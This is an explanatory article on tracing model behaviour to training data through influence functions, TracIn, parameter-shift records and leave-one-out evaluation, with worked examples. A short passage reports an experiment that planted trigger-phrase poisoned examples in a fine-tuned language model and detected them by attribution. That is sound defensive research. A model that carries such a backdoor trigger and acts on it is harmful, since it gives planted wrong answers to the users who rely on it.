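# Tracing model behaviour to training data: influence functions, TracIn and parameter-shift attribution

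## Background: how training examples change a model's weights

Training data attribution means working out which training examples are responsible for something a trained model does. For example, when a language model gives a wrong date or a classifier labels a photograph of a dog as a fish, an investigator may want to know which training documents or photographs led to that result. An attribution method gives each training example a score. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, describe the aim as apportioning credit and blame for a model's behaviour among its training data. The question predates modern neural networks. In the 1970s, statisticians working on linear regression wanted to know which data points had distorted a fitted line.

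### One step of training

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly one unit in the network affects another. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the list of all parameters, and $\theta_t$ for their values after $t$ training steps. In a large language model, $\theta$ has billions of entries.

The loss $\ell(z,\theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on an example $z$. In a language model, $z$ is a stretch of text, and the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta)$ is a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases, so moving the parameters a small step against the gradient lowers the loss on $z$.

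Training repeats this move many times. Averaging the gradient over the full training set at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random group of examples, the mini-batch $B_t$, and uses the average over that group:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{z \in B_t}\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. It usually changes over the run according to a schedule.

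Suppose a model with a single parameter $\theta$ predicts $y$ as $\theta x$, the loss is half the squared error, and $\theta$ is currently 1. Example $a$ has $x=2$ and $y=6$. The model predicts 2, which is 4 too low, and the gradient is $-4 \times 2 = -8$. Example $b$ has $x=1$ and $y=0$. The model predicts 1, and the gradient is $+1$. If the mini-batch consists of these two examples and the learning rate is 0.1, the average gradient is $-3.5$ and $\theta$ moves to 1.35. The loss on $a$ falls from 8 to about 5.4, and the loss on $b$ rises from 0.5 to about 0.9.

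The SGD update is a sum, so each example contributes a definite share, $-\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta_t)$. Here $a$ pushed $\theta$ up by 0.4 and $b$ pushed it down by 0.05. An example's share depends on $\theta_t$, so the same text can move the weights a lot early in training and hardly at all once the model predicts it well. *Traceprop* (2026) points out that training code already computes these per-example gradients to get the average and then discards them, and it proposes logging them during the run.

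### What Adam and AdamW add

Few large language models train with plain SGD. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced an optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into updates) that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. With $g_t$ for the mini-batch gradient:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

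$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The default settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, so $m_t$ mostly reflects the last ten or so steps and $v_t$ the last thousand. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ evens out the step sizes, so the update would be practically the same if every gradient were a hundred times larger.

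AdamW changes how Adam handles weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Common implementations of Adam had applied weight decay by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that Adam then divides the decay by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ along with the rest of the update, so weights with a history of large gradients decay too little. AdamW subtracts $\eta_t\lambda\theta_t$ separately, without this division. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical value of $\lambda$ for language models. The decay term moves the weights at every step but doesn't depend on the examples in the current mini-batch.

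These changes complicate attribution, because an Adam update does not split neatly into one share per example. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. An example's gradient affects later steps through the running averages. Adam also divides by a term computed from the squared gradient, so removing one example from a mini-batch rescales what the other examples contribute.

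The choice of optimizer may alter which examples count as valuable. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated each example's Shapley value under SGD and under Adam, using the same dataset and architecture. An example's Shapley value averages its contribution over many subsets of the data. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. Both sets came from random sampling, and sampling noise also lowers a correlation, so the true disagreement may be smaller than that figure suggests.

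Optimizers also keep changing. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that AdamW became the default in many deep-learning frameworks, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes language models trained with a newer optimizer, Muon, for most of the network and AdamW for only the embeddings, the prediction head and a few smaller parts. A score derived for plain SGD can therefore misdescribe the models that people most want to explain.

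### Trajectories, curvature and the parts of a network

The sequence $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ is the trajectory of a training run, and a checkpoint is a copy of the parameters that the developers save during the run. Many developers publish only the last checkpoint. The Allen Institute for AI released every intermediate checkpoint of its Olmo 3 models together with the training data (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*), so outsiders can study the whole trajectory. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra argued for this kind of study by adapting a saying about evolution: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." However, a checkpoint that contains only $\theta$ doesn't include Adam's running averages or the order in which the examples came.

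The Hessian, written $H$, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how the slope changes as the parameters move. In the one-parameter model, the second derivative of the loss is $x^2$, which is 4 for example $a$ and 1 for example $b$, so the curvature of the average loss is 2.5. If an added example has a given gradient, it shifts the trained parameters only a little in a direction where the loss curves sharply, because the loss on the other examples rises quickly there, but it shifts them much further in a flat direction. A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, or $10^{18}$ for a billion parameters. A matrix of that size is too large to store in practice, so methods that need the Hessian use approximations.

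Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Since each neuron has its own weights, an investigator can look for the training examples that changed those weights. But a single neuron can be hard to interpret because it can contribute to several features of a computation, depending on the context, which Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats as a basic difficulty.

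### The attribution problem and its uses

Given a training set $z_1, \dots, z_n$, a trained model $\theta_T$ and a query $q$, which consists of an input and the output under study, the task is to score each example $z_i$ for its part in the model's behaviour on $q$. The usual measure of that behaviour is the loss $\ell(q,\theta_T)$, which is low when the model finds the output likely. Other measures are possible, and the units scored need not be individual examples. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, list work that scores single tokens (words or pieces of words), groups of examples or whole domains of text. An example's "part" in the behaviour also needs a definition, and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, found that different definitions can rank the same examples differently even when the computation is exact.

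When a model makes an error, the dataset's owner can use such scores to check the highest-scoring training examples for wrong labels, or for poisoned examples planted by an attacker. A developer can use the scores to look for the source of a false statement, or to choose data that will improve a particular skill. The scores could also help to set payments to people whose writing was used for training.

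*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues scored the training documents of Pythia-160M, a small language model, for their contribution to its toxic outputs. Removing the top-scoring 10% of documents cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of them cut it by 33%, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, worsened by 21%. The document scores had mixed passages of real abuse with odd tokens in harmless text and common function words. When the researchers corrected for this and targeted tokens instead of whole documents, penalising about 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten with little loss of fluency.

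Matlin and colleagues caution that text that helped form an ability may be of little use to a model that already has it. A high score for past contribution therefore doesn't prove that the text would be useful to select for future training.

### The cost of retraining

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to delete it, retrain the model from scratch, and compare the two models on $q$. Measuring every example this way takes one retraining per example. This is easy for a regression on a few hundred points, and for small neural networks researchers use retraining as the standard for judging methods that need less computation.

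Retraining a large language model once for each omitted document is impractical. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at 2.75 million dollars, assuming two dollars per GPU-hour. They do not count documents in the same way as Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), who report in *OLMoTrace* that the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the previous model of that size, contained 3.2 billion documents. At Olmo 3's price, retraining once for each of those documents would cost nearly nine quadrillion dollars and take almost 500 million years on the same cluster.

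Retraining a model without a document is expensive, and it may not reveal that document's effect. Two runs on identical data differ because the random seed and the order of the examples affect the result, and the effect of one document among billions can be too small to distinguish from that variation. An investigator would have to repeat each retraining several times and average the results. If a hundred pages contain the same sentence, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, although deleting all hundred might remove the behaviour. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a group of related examples can have a much larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. Testing every possible group of $n$ training examples would take $2^n$ retrainings.

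### Effect on the model and resemblance to the output

Searching the training data for text that resembles an output takes far less compute than retraining, but it doesn't show whether that text affected the model. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two senses of "attribution". Corroborative attribution finds sources that support an output, for example because they contain it word for word. Contributive attribution finds training data that made a difference to the model, compared with a model trained without those data.

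Their example is a model that gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. A web page with that figure corroborates the answer from any model, whether or not the page was in its training set. The page contributed to the answer only if training without it would have changed the model's loss on the answer or, by a stricter test, the answer itself.

OLMoTrace is a corroborative search tool. It finds verbatim matches between a model's response and its full training data, which is 4.6 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 32B. A search takes about 4.5 seconds on average because the index of the text is sorted in advance. Liu and colleagues choose matches partly because they expect overlapping text to be influential, but they warn readers not to treat a match as a cause of the output. A sentence that appears on thousands of pages will match exactly even though no single page matters, and a document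 that shares no phrase with the output may still have taught the model the format or reasoning it used. Evidence from matches and evidence of influence are strongest together. Worledge and colleagues suggest a possible criterion for memorisation, which is that a passage matches the output exactly and also had a large effect on it.

### Two families of method

The methods in the following sections all try to learn how training examples affect the model without retraining it once per example. Influence functions, TracIn and unrolled differentiation compare the gradient of the loss on a training example with the gradient of the loss on the query to estimate whether training on the example lowered or raised the query's loss. They differ in which points of the training trajectory they use and in how they treat curvature and later training steps.

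Parameter-shift attribution uses a record of how far each example moved each weight during training. An investigator doesn't need a query, and can pick a weight or a neuron and look up the examples that caused its largest shifts. The record has to be made during training, because the final weights contain only the sum of these shifts. In the one-parameter model, the record would show that $a$ moved $\theta$ by $+0.4$ and $b$ moved it by $-0.05$. A gradient comparison with $b$ as the query would multiply the gradient of $a$, $-8$, by the gradient of $b$, $+1$, and the negative product would indicate that the update from $a$ made the model worse on $b$.

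## What it means for an example to have influence

To call a training example influential is to compare the trained model with another model that someone could have trained instead. Li and colleagues specify that comparison in three parts. The behaviour $B$ is a number measured on the query, such as its loss. The intervention $P$ is the change made to the training example, such as deleting it or giving it more weight. The training process $T$ is whatever follows the change and produces the counterfactual model, from a complete retraining down to a single gradient step. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the actual model and $\theta^{\mathrm{cf}}$ for those of the counterfactual one, the influence of example $z$ on query $q$ is

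$$I(q,z)=\mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta^{\mathrm{cf}})-B(q;\theta)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over any randomness in training. A positive value means that the intervention raised $B$. If $B$ is the query's loss and the intervention is removal, a positive value marks an example that had been helping. If the intervention is extra weight, a positive value marks one that does harm.

Four common notions of influence usually share the same behaviour, the query's loss, but differ in the other two parts:

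| Notion of influence | Change to the example | Training that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | Delete it from the dataset | Train again from the start |
| Infinitesimal reweighting | Raise its weight in the training loss by a vanishingly small amount | Let the parameters settle at the new minimum nearby |
| Single extra update | Use it for one more gradient step | None |
| Trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect | Delete it from one mini-batch | Replay the remaining steps with the same mini-batches |

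Influence functions estimate the response to infinitesimal reweighting, using the inverse Hessian. The trajectory-specific effect goes back to work by Hara and colleagues in 2019, and Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, gave it its present name. Suppose $z$ was in the mini-batch at step $s$. Taking out its share of that update gives

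$$\theta'_{s+1}=\theta_{s+1}+\frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\theta_s)$$

Training then continues with the original mini-batches and learning rates, but computes gradients at the altered parameters. The effect is $\ell(q,\theta'_T)-\ell(q,\theta_T)$. An example used at three training steps has three such effects, one for each step, but only one leave-one-out effect.

### Exact rankings that disagree

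Li and colleagues measured how much the specification matters by fitting a logistic regression to 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. This model has a single best setting of its parameters, so they could compute the counterfactual models accurately and rule out poor approximation as a cause of disagreement. They changed one part of the specification at a time, ranked 1,000 candidate training images for each of 1,000 queries, and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. As a check, they repeated the comparisons with a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes.

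| Part changed | Rankings compared | $\tau$, FashionMNIST | $\tau$, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour | Query loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight | 0.980 to 0.771 | near 0 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Training process | One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.058 |

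The hard margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, where a logit is the model's raw score for a class before scores are converted to probabilities. On FashionMNIST, agreement between the effects of removing an image and giving it extra weight fell from 0.980 to 0.771 as the added weight grew. On CIFAR-10, the two effects were unrelated, probably because the network has no unique optimum and small differences in where the optimizer stops can outweigh the effect of one image.

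The one-step response and the inverse-Hessian response show near-zero agreement because curvature limits how far re-optimisation moves the parameters but does not affect a single gradient step. Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures of 100 and 1, and the query's gradient is $(1,1)$. Example $u$ has the gradient $(10,0)$ and example $v$ has $(0,1)$. Their dot products with the query's gradient are 10 and 1, so $u$ ranks first for a single step. If each entry of the examples' gradients is first divided by the matching curvature, the dot products become 0.1 and 1, and $v$ ranks first. On FashionMNIST, the two rankings agreed more at the top, where they shared 38% of their top 5% of examples, compared with the 5% overlap expected by chance.

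Two attribution methods can therefore disagree without either being inaccurate. Li and colleagues use "approximation error" only for the gap between a method's score and the exact result under the same specification.

The choice of behaviour also matters in language models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples of science questions, including 500 poisoned ones that paired a trigger phrase in a certain context with a wrong answer. They searched for the poisoned examples with TracIn, which adds up gradient agreement over checkpoints. The detection score was 0.48 when $B$ was the loss on the whole response and 0.87 when $B$ was the logit of the wrong answer, while random ranking gets about 0.1. Retraining without the top 10% of examples in the second ranking cut the attack's success rate from 81% to about 5%. The loss on a whole response averages over many words of explanation,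 which probably obscured the effect of the one token that the poison had changed.

### What would change without an example, and what it did

A record of parameter shifts, by contrast, describes what an example contributed to the training run that actually took place. Under plain SGD, this contribution matches the counterfactual effect immediately after the step, but the two diverge as training continues. They match at first because leaving the example out would have changed the weights by exactly its share of the update.

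Suppose the training set contains the same sentence twice, and the model trains on it at step 100 and again at step 9,000. Each copy has a leave-one-out effect near zero, because the model can still learn the sentence from the other copy. In a record of the updates, the copy at step 100 would probably show the larger shift, because the model already predicted the sentence fairly well by step 9,000. The trajectory-specific effects also depend on the order, since the later copy can make up for a missing earlier one. As Wang and colleagues point out, an influence function computed on the final model gives identical examples the same score regardless of when they appeared in training.

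History and counterfactual also differ when later training overwrites what the model learned from an example. In the one-parameter model of the previous section, the update from examples $a$ and $b$ moved $\theta$ from 1 to 1.35. Without $a$ it would have moved to 0.95, so $a$ contributed 0.4. Suppose the next mini-batch contains only one example $c$, with $x=3$ and $y=3$, and the learning rate is again 0.1. Now $\theta$ moves to 1.035 in the actual run and to 0.995 in the run without $a$. The difference has shrunk to 0.04, although the training record still includes the increase of 0.4 from $a$. The effect of removing $a$ on the model's loss on $a$ itself has also shrunk, from about 3.0 to 0.3.

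Example $c$ fits best when $\theta$ is 1, and $a$ fits best when $\theta$ is 3, so training on $c$ undid much of the change from $a$. However, the effect of $a$ would have shrunk just as much without this conflict. If $c$ had $y=9$, it would also fit best when $\theta$ is 3, and the two runs would end at 2.835 and 2.795, which are also 0.04 apart. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in language models, where an early example's effect on the final model falls most when later examples resemble it. They distinguish this from forgetting, in which the model loses what it had learned.

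The right measure depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know whether deleting a document would change the model needs the counterfactual effect, while a researcher studying how a neuron got its current weights needs the training history, including updates that later ones cancelled.

### Why one retraining is a poor reference

Even when a small model is quick to retrain, differences between random seeds make the leave-one-out effect hard to measure. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained models many times on random halves of three datasets and divided the variance due to the seed by the variance due to the choice of half. The median ratio over queries was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text.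 So on CIFAR-10, the seed mattered more than which 25,000 of the 50,000 images the model was trained on. BERT and GPT-2 started from pretrained weights, which removes most of the randomness in the starting point and may explain their lower ratios.

Removing one image has a far smaller effect than removing 25,000. If removing it shifts the average output by a hundredth of the standard deviation between seeds, an investigator needs to retrain the model about 80,000 times with the image and another 80,000 times without it for the shift to be twice its standard error.

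Fixing the seed does not solve the problem. With a fixed batch size, deleting one example can change the step at which every later example appears. Training can also be chaotic, so that a tiny change early on sends the model to a different region of parameter space. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. Let $\mu_D$ be the distribution of the measured behaviour over random seeds when the training set is $D$. The distributional influence of $z$ is

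$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z)=\Delta\left(\mu_D,\ \mu_{D\setminus z}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is some measure of the difference between two distributions. It can be the difference of their means or of their variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. These choices can pick out different examples. In a regression on artificial data, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one point whose removal shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly, but the predictions of different runs then spread much further apart.

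Earlier researchers had found almost no correlation between the predictions of influence functions and the results of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute much of this to noise. They used unrolled differentiation to predict a model's output after the removal of a single training example. The predicted and actual outputs were almost uncorrelated in individual runs, but clearly correlated when averaged over seeds. Noise can therefore hide an accurate prediction, although the test does not rule out other sources of error.

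Averaging scores over seeds also helped when Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 to improve an image classifier. They chose the images using either one model's scores, in which case they retrained with that model's seed, or scores averaged over ten models. Both choices raised test accuracy, but the mean gain was larger with the averaged scores.

### The linear datamodeling score

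The effect of removing a large part of the training data is easier to distinguish from noise than the effect of removing one example. *TRAK* (Park et al., 2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which uses this fact to evaluate attribution methods. An evaluator retrains the model on random subsets of the training set, preferably with several seeds per subset, and records the average behaviour on a query for each subset. The attribution method predicts this behaviour by summing the scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and observed behaviour, averaged over queries.

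Take four training examples with scores $a=3$, $b=2$, $c=1$ and $d=-1$, where a positive score means that the example raises the model's margin on the query. There are six subsets of two examples, and the observed margins here are invented:

| Subset | Predicted sum | Predicted rank | Observed margin | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a,b$ | 5 | 1 | 1.7 | 3 |
| $a,c$ | 4 | 2 | 2.6 | 1 |
| $b,c$ | 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 2 |
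| $a,d$ | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 4 |
| $b,d$ | 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 5 |
| $c,d$ | 0 | 6 | 0.4 | 6 |

The squared differences in rank, $d^2$, add up to 6. For $M$ subsets, Spearman's formula is $1-6\sum d^2/(M(M^2-1))$, which gives $1-36/210$, or about 0.83. Real evaluations use more subsets; for example, the benchmarks in the software library *dattri* (2024) use 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data.

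Seed noise lowers the LDS even when the attribution is perfect. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of seed variance to subset variance and the evaluator averages $R$ seeds per subset, Vary and colleagues show that the expected correlation is

$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation without noise. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlations differed from it by only about 0.02 in their tests. With the CIFAR-10 ratio of 3.43, a perfect method would reach about 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five. With BERT's ratio it would reach 0.98 with five. Comparing the raw LDS of a method across datasets can therefore be misleading. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and correct for it, which let them reproduce the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

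A high LDS is evidence about large removals and average behaviour. Park and colleagues found that scores measured on subsets containing half the data correlated strongly with those measured on subsets containing three quarters, but removing a quarter of the data is very different from removing one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose replacing the average with other distributional measures, so that evaluations also reward methods that predict changes in spread.

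### Why single effects do not add up

In the table above, the method went wrong on the subset $\{a,b\}$. This would happen if $a$ and $b$ were near-duplicates, because each is useful without the other and adding their scores counts what they share twice. The effect of removing a group $S$ is $\ell(q,\theta_{D\setminus S})-\ell(q,\theta_D)$, where the subscript gives the data used for training. Influence functions usually estimate this effect by adding the scores of the group's members. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that this additivity comes from the first-order approximation and doesn't hold in real retraining.

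Suppose a model's answer to a question depends on two documents. If they are redundant, either one is enough for a correct answer. If they are complementary, the model needs both. Counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the losses in correctness are:

| | Redundant | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one document | 0 | 1 |
| Add up the two single effects | 0 | 2 |
| Remove both documents | 1 | 1 |
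| Shapley value of each document | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) explains such differences by the context in which each measure adds an example. The leave-one-out effect is an example's contribution when all the others are present. The Shapley value averages its contribution over contexts of every size, from no other examples to all of them. Shapley values add up to 1 here, but they are 0.5 in both cases, so they cannot show whether the documents are redundant or complementary.

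Any method that gives each example one fixed score and adds the scores up ignores interactions between examples. Heidari and colleagues tested how much this matters by training transformers on chains of simple arithmetic relations. Each chain needed two relations from the data under test, and three interchangeable groups of training data taught each relation. They fitted predictors to the results of 1,024 retrainings, then used them to predict the effect of removing all three groups that taught one relation. A predictor that allowed for interactions had about half the error of a linear one. They had designed this task to have strong interactions, and the gap was smaller in a more ordinary setting, where they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on facts about sports and music. There, the linear predictor explained 58% of the variation between unseen subsets, and a predictor with interactions explained 67%.

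Heo and colleagues estimate the influence of a group of examples by summing their individual influences and adding a correction for each pair. For logistic regression, they prove that two similar examples are redundant if their labels agree and complementary if their labels differ. On six combinations of dataset and model, the corrected estimates ranked the effects of removing groups more accurately than the uncorrected sum, with retraining as the reference. A correction for pairs can still miss a behaviour that depends on three or more examples together, such as an answer that combines facts from several documents.

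## Influence functions: derivation and computation

The influence function comes from robust statistics, the study of how far a few unusual data points can distort an estimate. In *The influence curve and its role in robust estimation* (1974), Frank Hampel considered mixing a tiny share $\epsilon$ of data at a point $x$ into the distribution behind an estimate. The influence of $x$ is the rate at which the estimate changes as $\epsilon$ rises from zero. For a mean $\mu$ it is $x-\mu$, which grows without limit as $x$ moves away from $\mu$. For a median it is limited, because moving a distant point further out does not change the median.

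R. Dennis Cook worked on deletion instead. Cook's distance, from a 1977 paper on linear regression, adds up the squared changes in all the fitted values when an analyst leaves out data point $i$:

$$D_i=\frac{\sum_j(\hat y_j-\hat y_{j(i)})^2}{p\,s^2}=\frac{e_i^2}{p\,s^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}$$

Here $\hat y_{j(i)}$ is the prediction for point $j$ from a fit without point $i$, $p$ is the number of coefficients, $s^2$ is the estimated variance of the errors, and $e_i$ is the gap between point $i$ and the fitted line. The leverage $h_i=x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$ is high when the point's inputs are unusual. The right-hand expression can be computed without a second fit. It contains an inverse Hessian, since $X^\top X$ is the matrix of second derivatives of half the summed squared error.

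Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted this work to neural networks. Earlier studies had used very small datasets, such as one from 1980 with 24 data points and ten parameters.

### Deriving the formula

The derivation starts from parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average training loss $R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i\ell(z_i,\theta)$. Giving one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ changes the best parameters to

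$$\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\left[R(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)\right]$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon=0$. The first term becomes the Hessian times the rate at which the parameters move, and the second becomes the gradient of $z$:

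$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}+\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$$

The chain rule turns this movement of the parameters into a change in the query's loss:

$$\frac{d\,\ell(q,\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-\nabla\ell(q,\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$$

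Each example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$. Multiplying by that amount gives the estimated effect of removal:

$$\ell(q,\theta_{-z})-\ell(q,\theta^*)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla\ell(q,\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$$

As in the previous section, a positive removal effect marks a helpful example, and the effect of giving an example extra weight has the opposite sign. Some papers drop the minus sign, so a high score can mean a helpful or a harmful example depending on the paper. Many also drop the factor $1/n$, which doesn't affect the ranking.

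Because $H$ is symmetric, swapping $q$ and $z$ leaves the score unchanged. An example's score on itself is called its self-influence. It is never negative when the parameters are at a true minimum of this kind, and it is large for examples that the model can fit only by training on them. Koh and Liang used self-influence to find wrong labels. They flipped 10% of the labels in a spam filter's training set of 4,147 emails, then checked emails in order of self-influence. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than checking emails at random or by highest loss first.

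We can check the removal estimate against retraining in the one-parameter model from the background section. Suppose the training set contains only $a$ ($x=2$, $y=6$) and $b$ ($x=1$, $y=0$), and training continues until the loss stops falling. Then $\theta^*=2.4$, the gradients are $-2.4$ for $a$ and $+2.4$ for $b$, and the Hessian is 2.5. The formula predicts that removing $b$ will raise $\theta$ by $\frac12\times2.4/2.5=0.48$, while retraining raises it by 0.6. For $a$, the formula predicts a fall of 0.48, while retraining lowers $\theta$ by 2.4. The formula ignores the curvature that is removed along with an example, so each estimate is $1-h$ times the actual change, where $h$ is Cook's leverage, 0.2 for $b$ and 0.8 for $a$. With a hundred copies of each example, the predicted effect of removing one copy of $b$ is 0.00480 and the actual effect is 0.00481.

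The derivation therefore requires a change small enough for linear extrapolation from $\epsilon=0$ to $\epsilon=-1/n$. The parameters must also be at a minimum of the training objective so that the gradient condition holds, and the Hessian must be invertible so that this condition has a single solution nearby. Large neural networks rarely meet these requirements, and the next section examines the consequences.

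### What the inverse Hessian does

The eigenvectors of $H$ are directions in parameter space, each with its own curvature $\lambda_i$. If $c_i(q)$ and $c_i(z)$ are the components of the two gradients along direction $i$, the estimated effect of removal is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\frac{c_i(q)\,c_i(z)}{\lambda_i}$$

Dividing by $\lambda_i$ enlarges movement in flat directions, which the rest of the data constrains only weakly. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. In a language model, for instance, millions of sentences constrain the parameters that affect comma placement, so one more sentence would hardly move them. If only two pages mention the mayor of a small town, either page can cause a large change in the parameters that matter for the mayor's name.

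Koh and Liang tested the effect of leaving out the inverse Hessian on a logistic regression trained to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. In such a model, the dot product of two gradients is a positive number times $y_q y_z\,x_q^\top x_z$, where $y$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $x$ is the list of pixel values. Pixel values are never negative, so $x_q^\top x_z$ isn't either. Every training image with the query's label therefore counts as helpful under the plain dot product, and every other image as harmful. With the inverse Hessian included, Koh and Liang found that many training sevens harmed the model's prediction on a seven because they looked so different from it.

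### Solving for the inverse without building the matrix

Forming and inverting $H$ takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations for $p$ parameters. To avoid this, an investigator can compute the vector $s=H^{-1}\nabla\ell(q,\theta^*)$ once per query and take its dot product with each training gradient. Finding $s$ requires only products of $H$ with a vector $v$. Such a product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$:

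$$Hv=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{\nabla R(\theta^*+rv)-\nabla R(\theta^*)}{r}$$

Automatic differentiation computes this exactly, at about the cost of an ordinary gradient, and never stores $H$.

The conjugate gradient method finds $H^{-1}v$ by minimising $\frac12t^\top Ht-v^\top t$ over $t$. The gradient of this expression is $Ht-v$, which is zero when $t=H^{-1}v$. An exact solution can take $p$ iterations, though far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each iteration requires a pass through the whole training set.

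LiSSA (linear time stochastic second-order algorithm) replaces the full Hessian with an estimate $\tilde H$ from a few random examples. It starts from $r_0=v$ and repeats

$$r_j=v+(I-\alpha\tilde H)\,r_{j-1}$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant. When $r$ stops changing, $\alpha Hr=v$, so $\alpha r$ is the answer. In the one-parameter model, $H=2.5$. With $v=1$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the values of $r$ are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2, and $0.2\times2=0.4$, which is $1/2.5$. Flat directions take much longer. With the same $\alpha$ and a curvature of 0.001, $r$ needs more than 11,000 iterations to come within 10% of its final value. The constant can't be much larger, because the recursion diverges if $\alpha$ is too big for the steepest direction.

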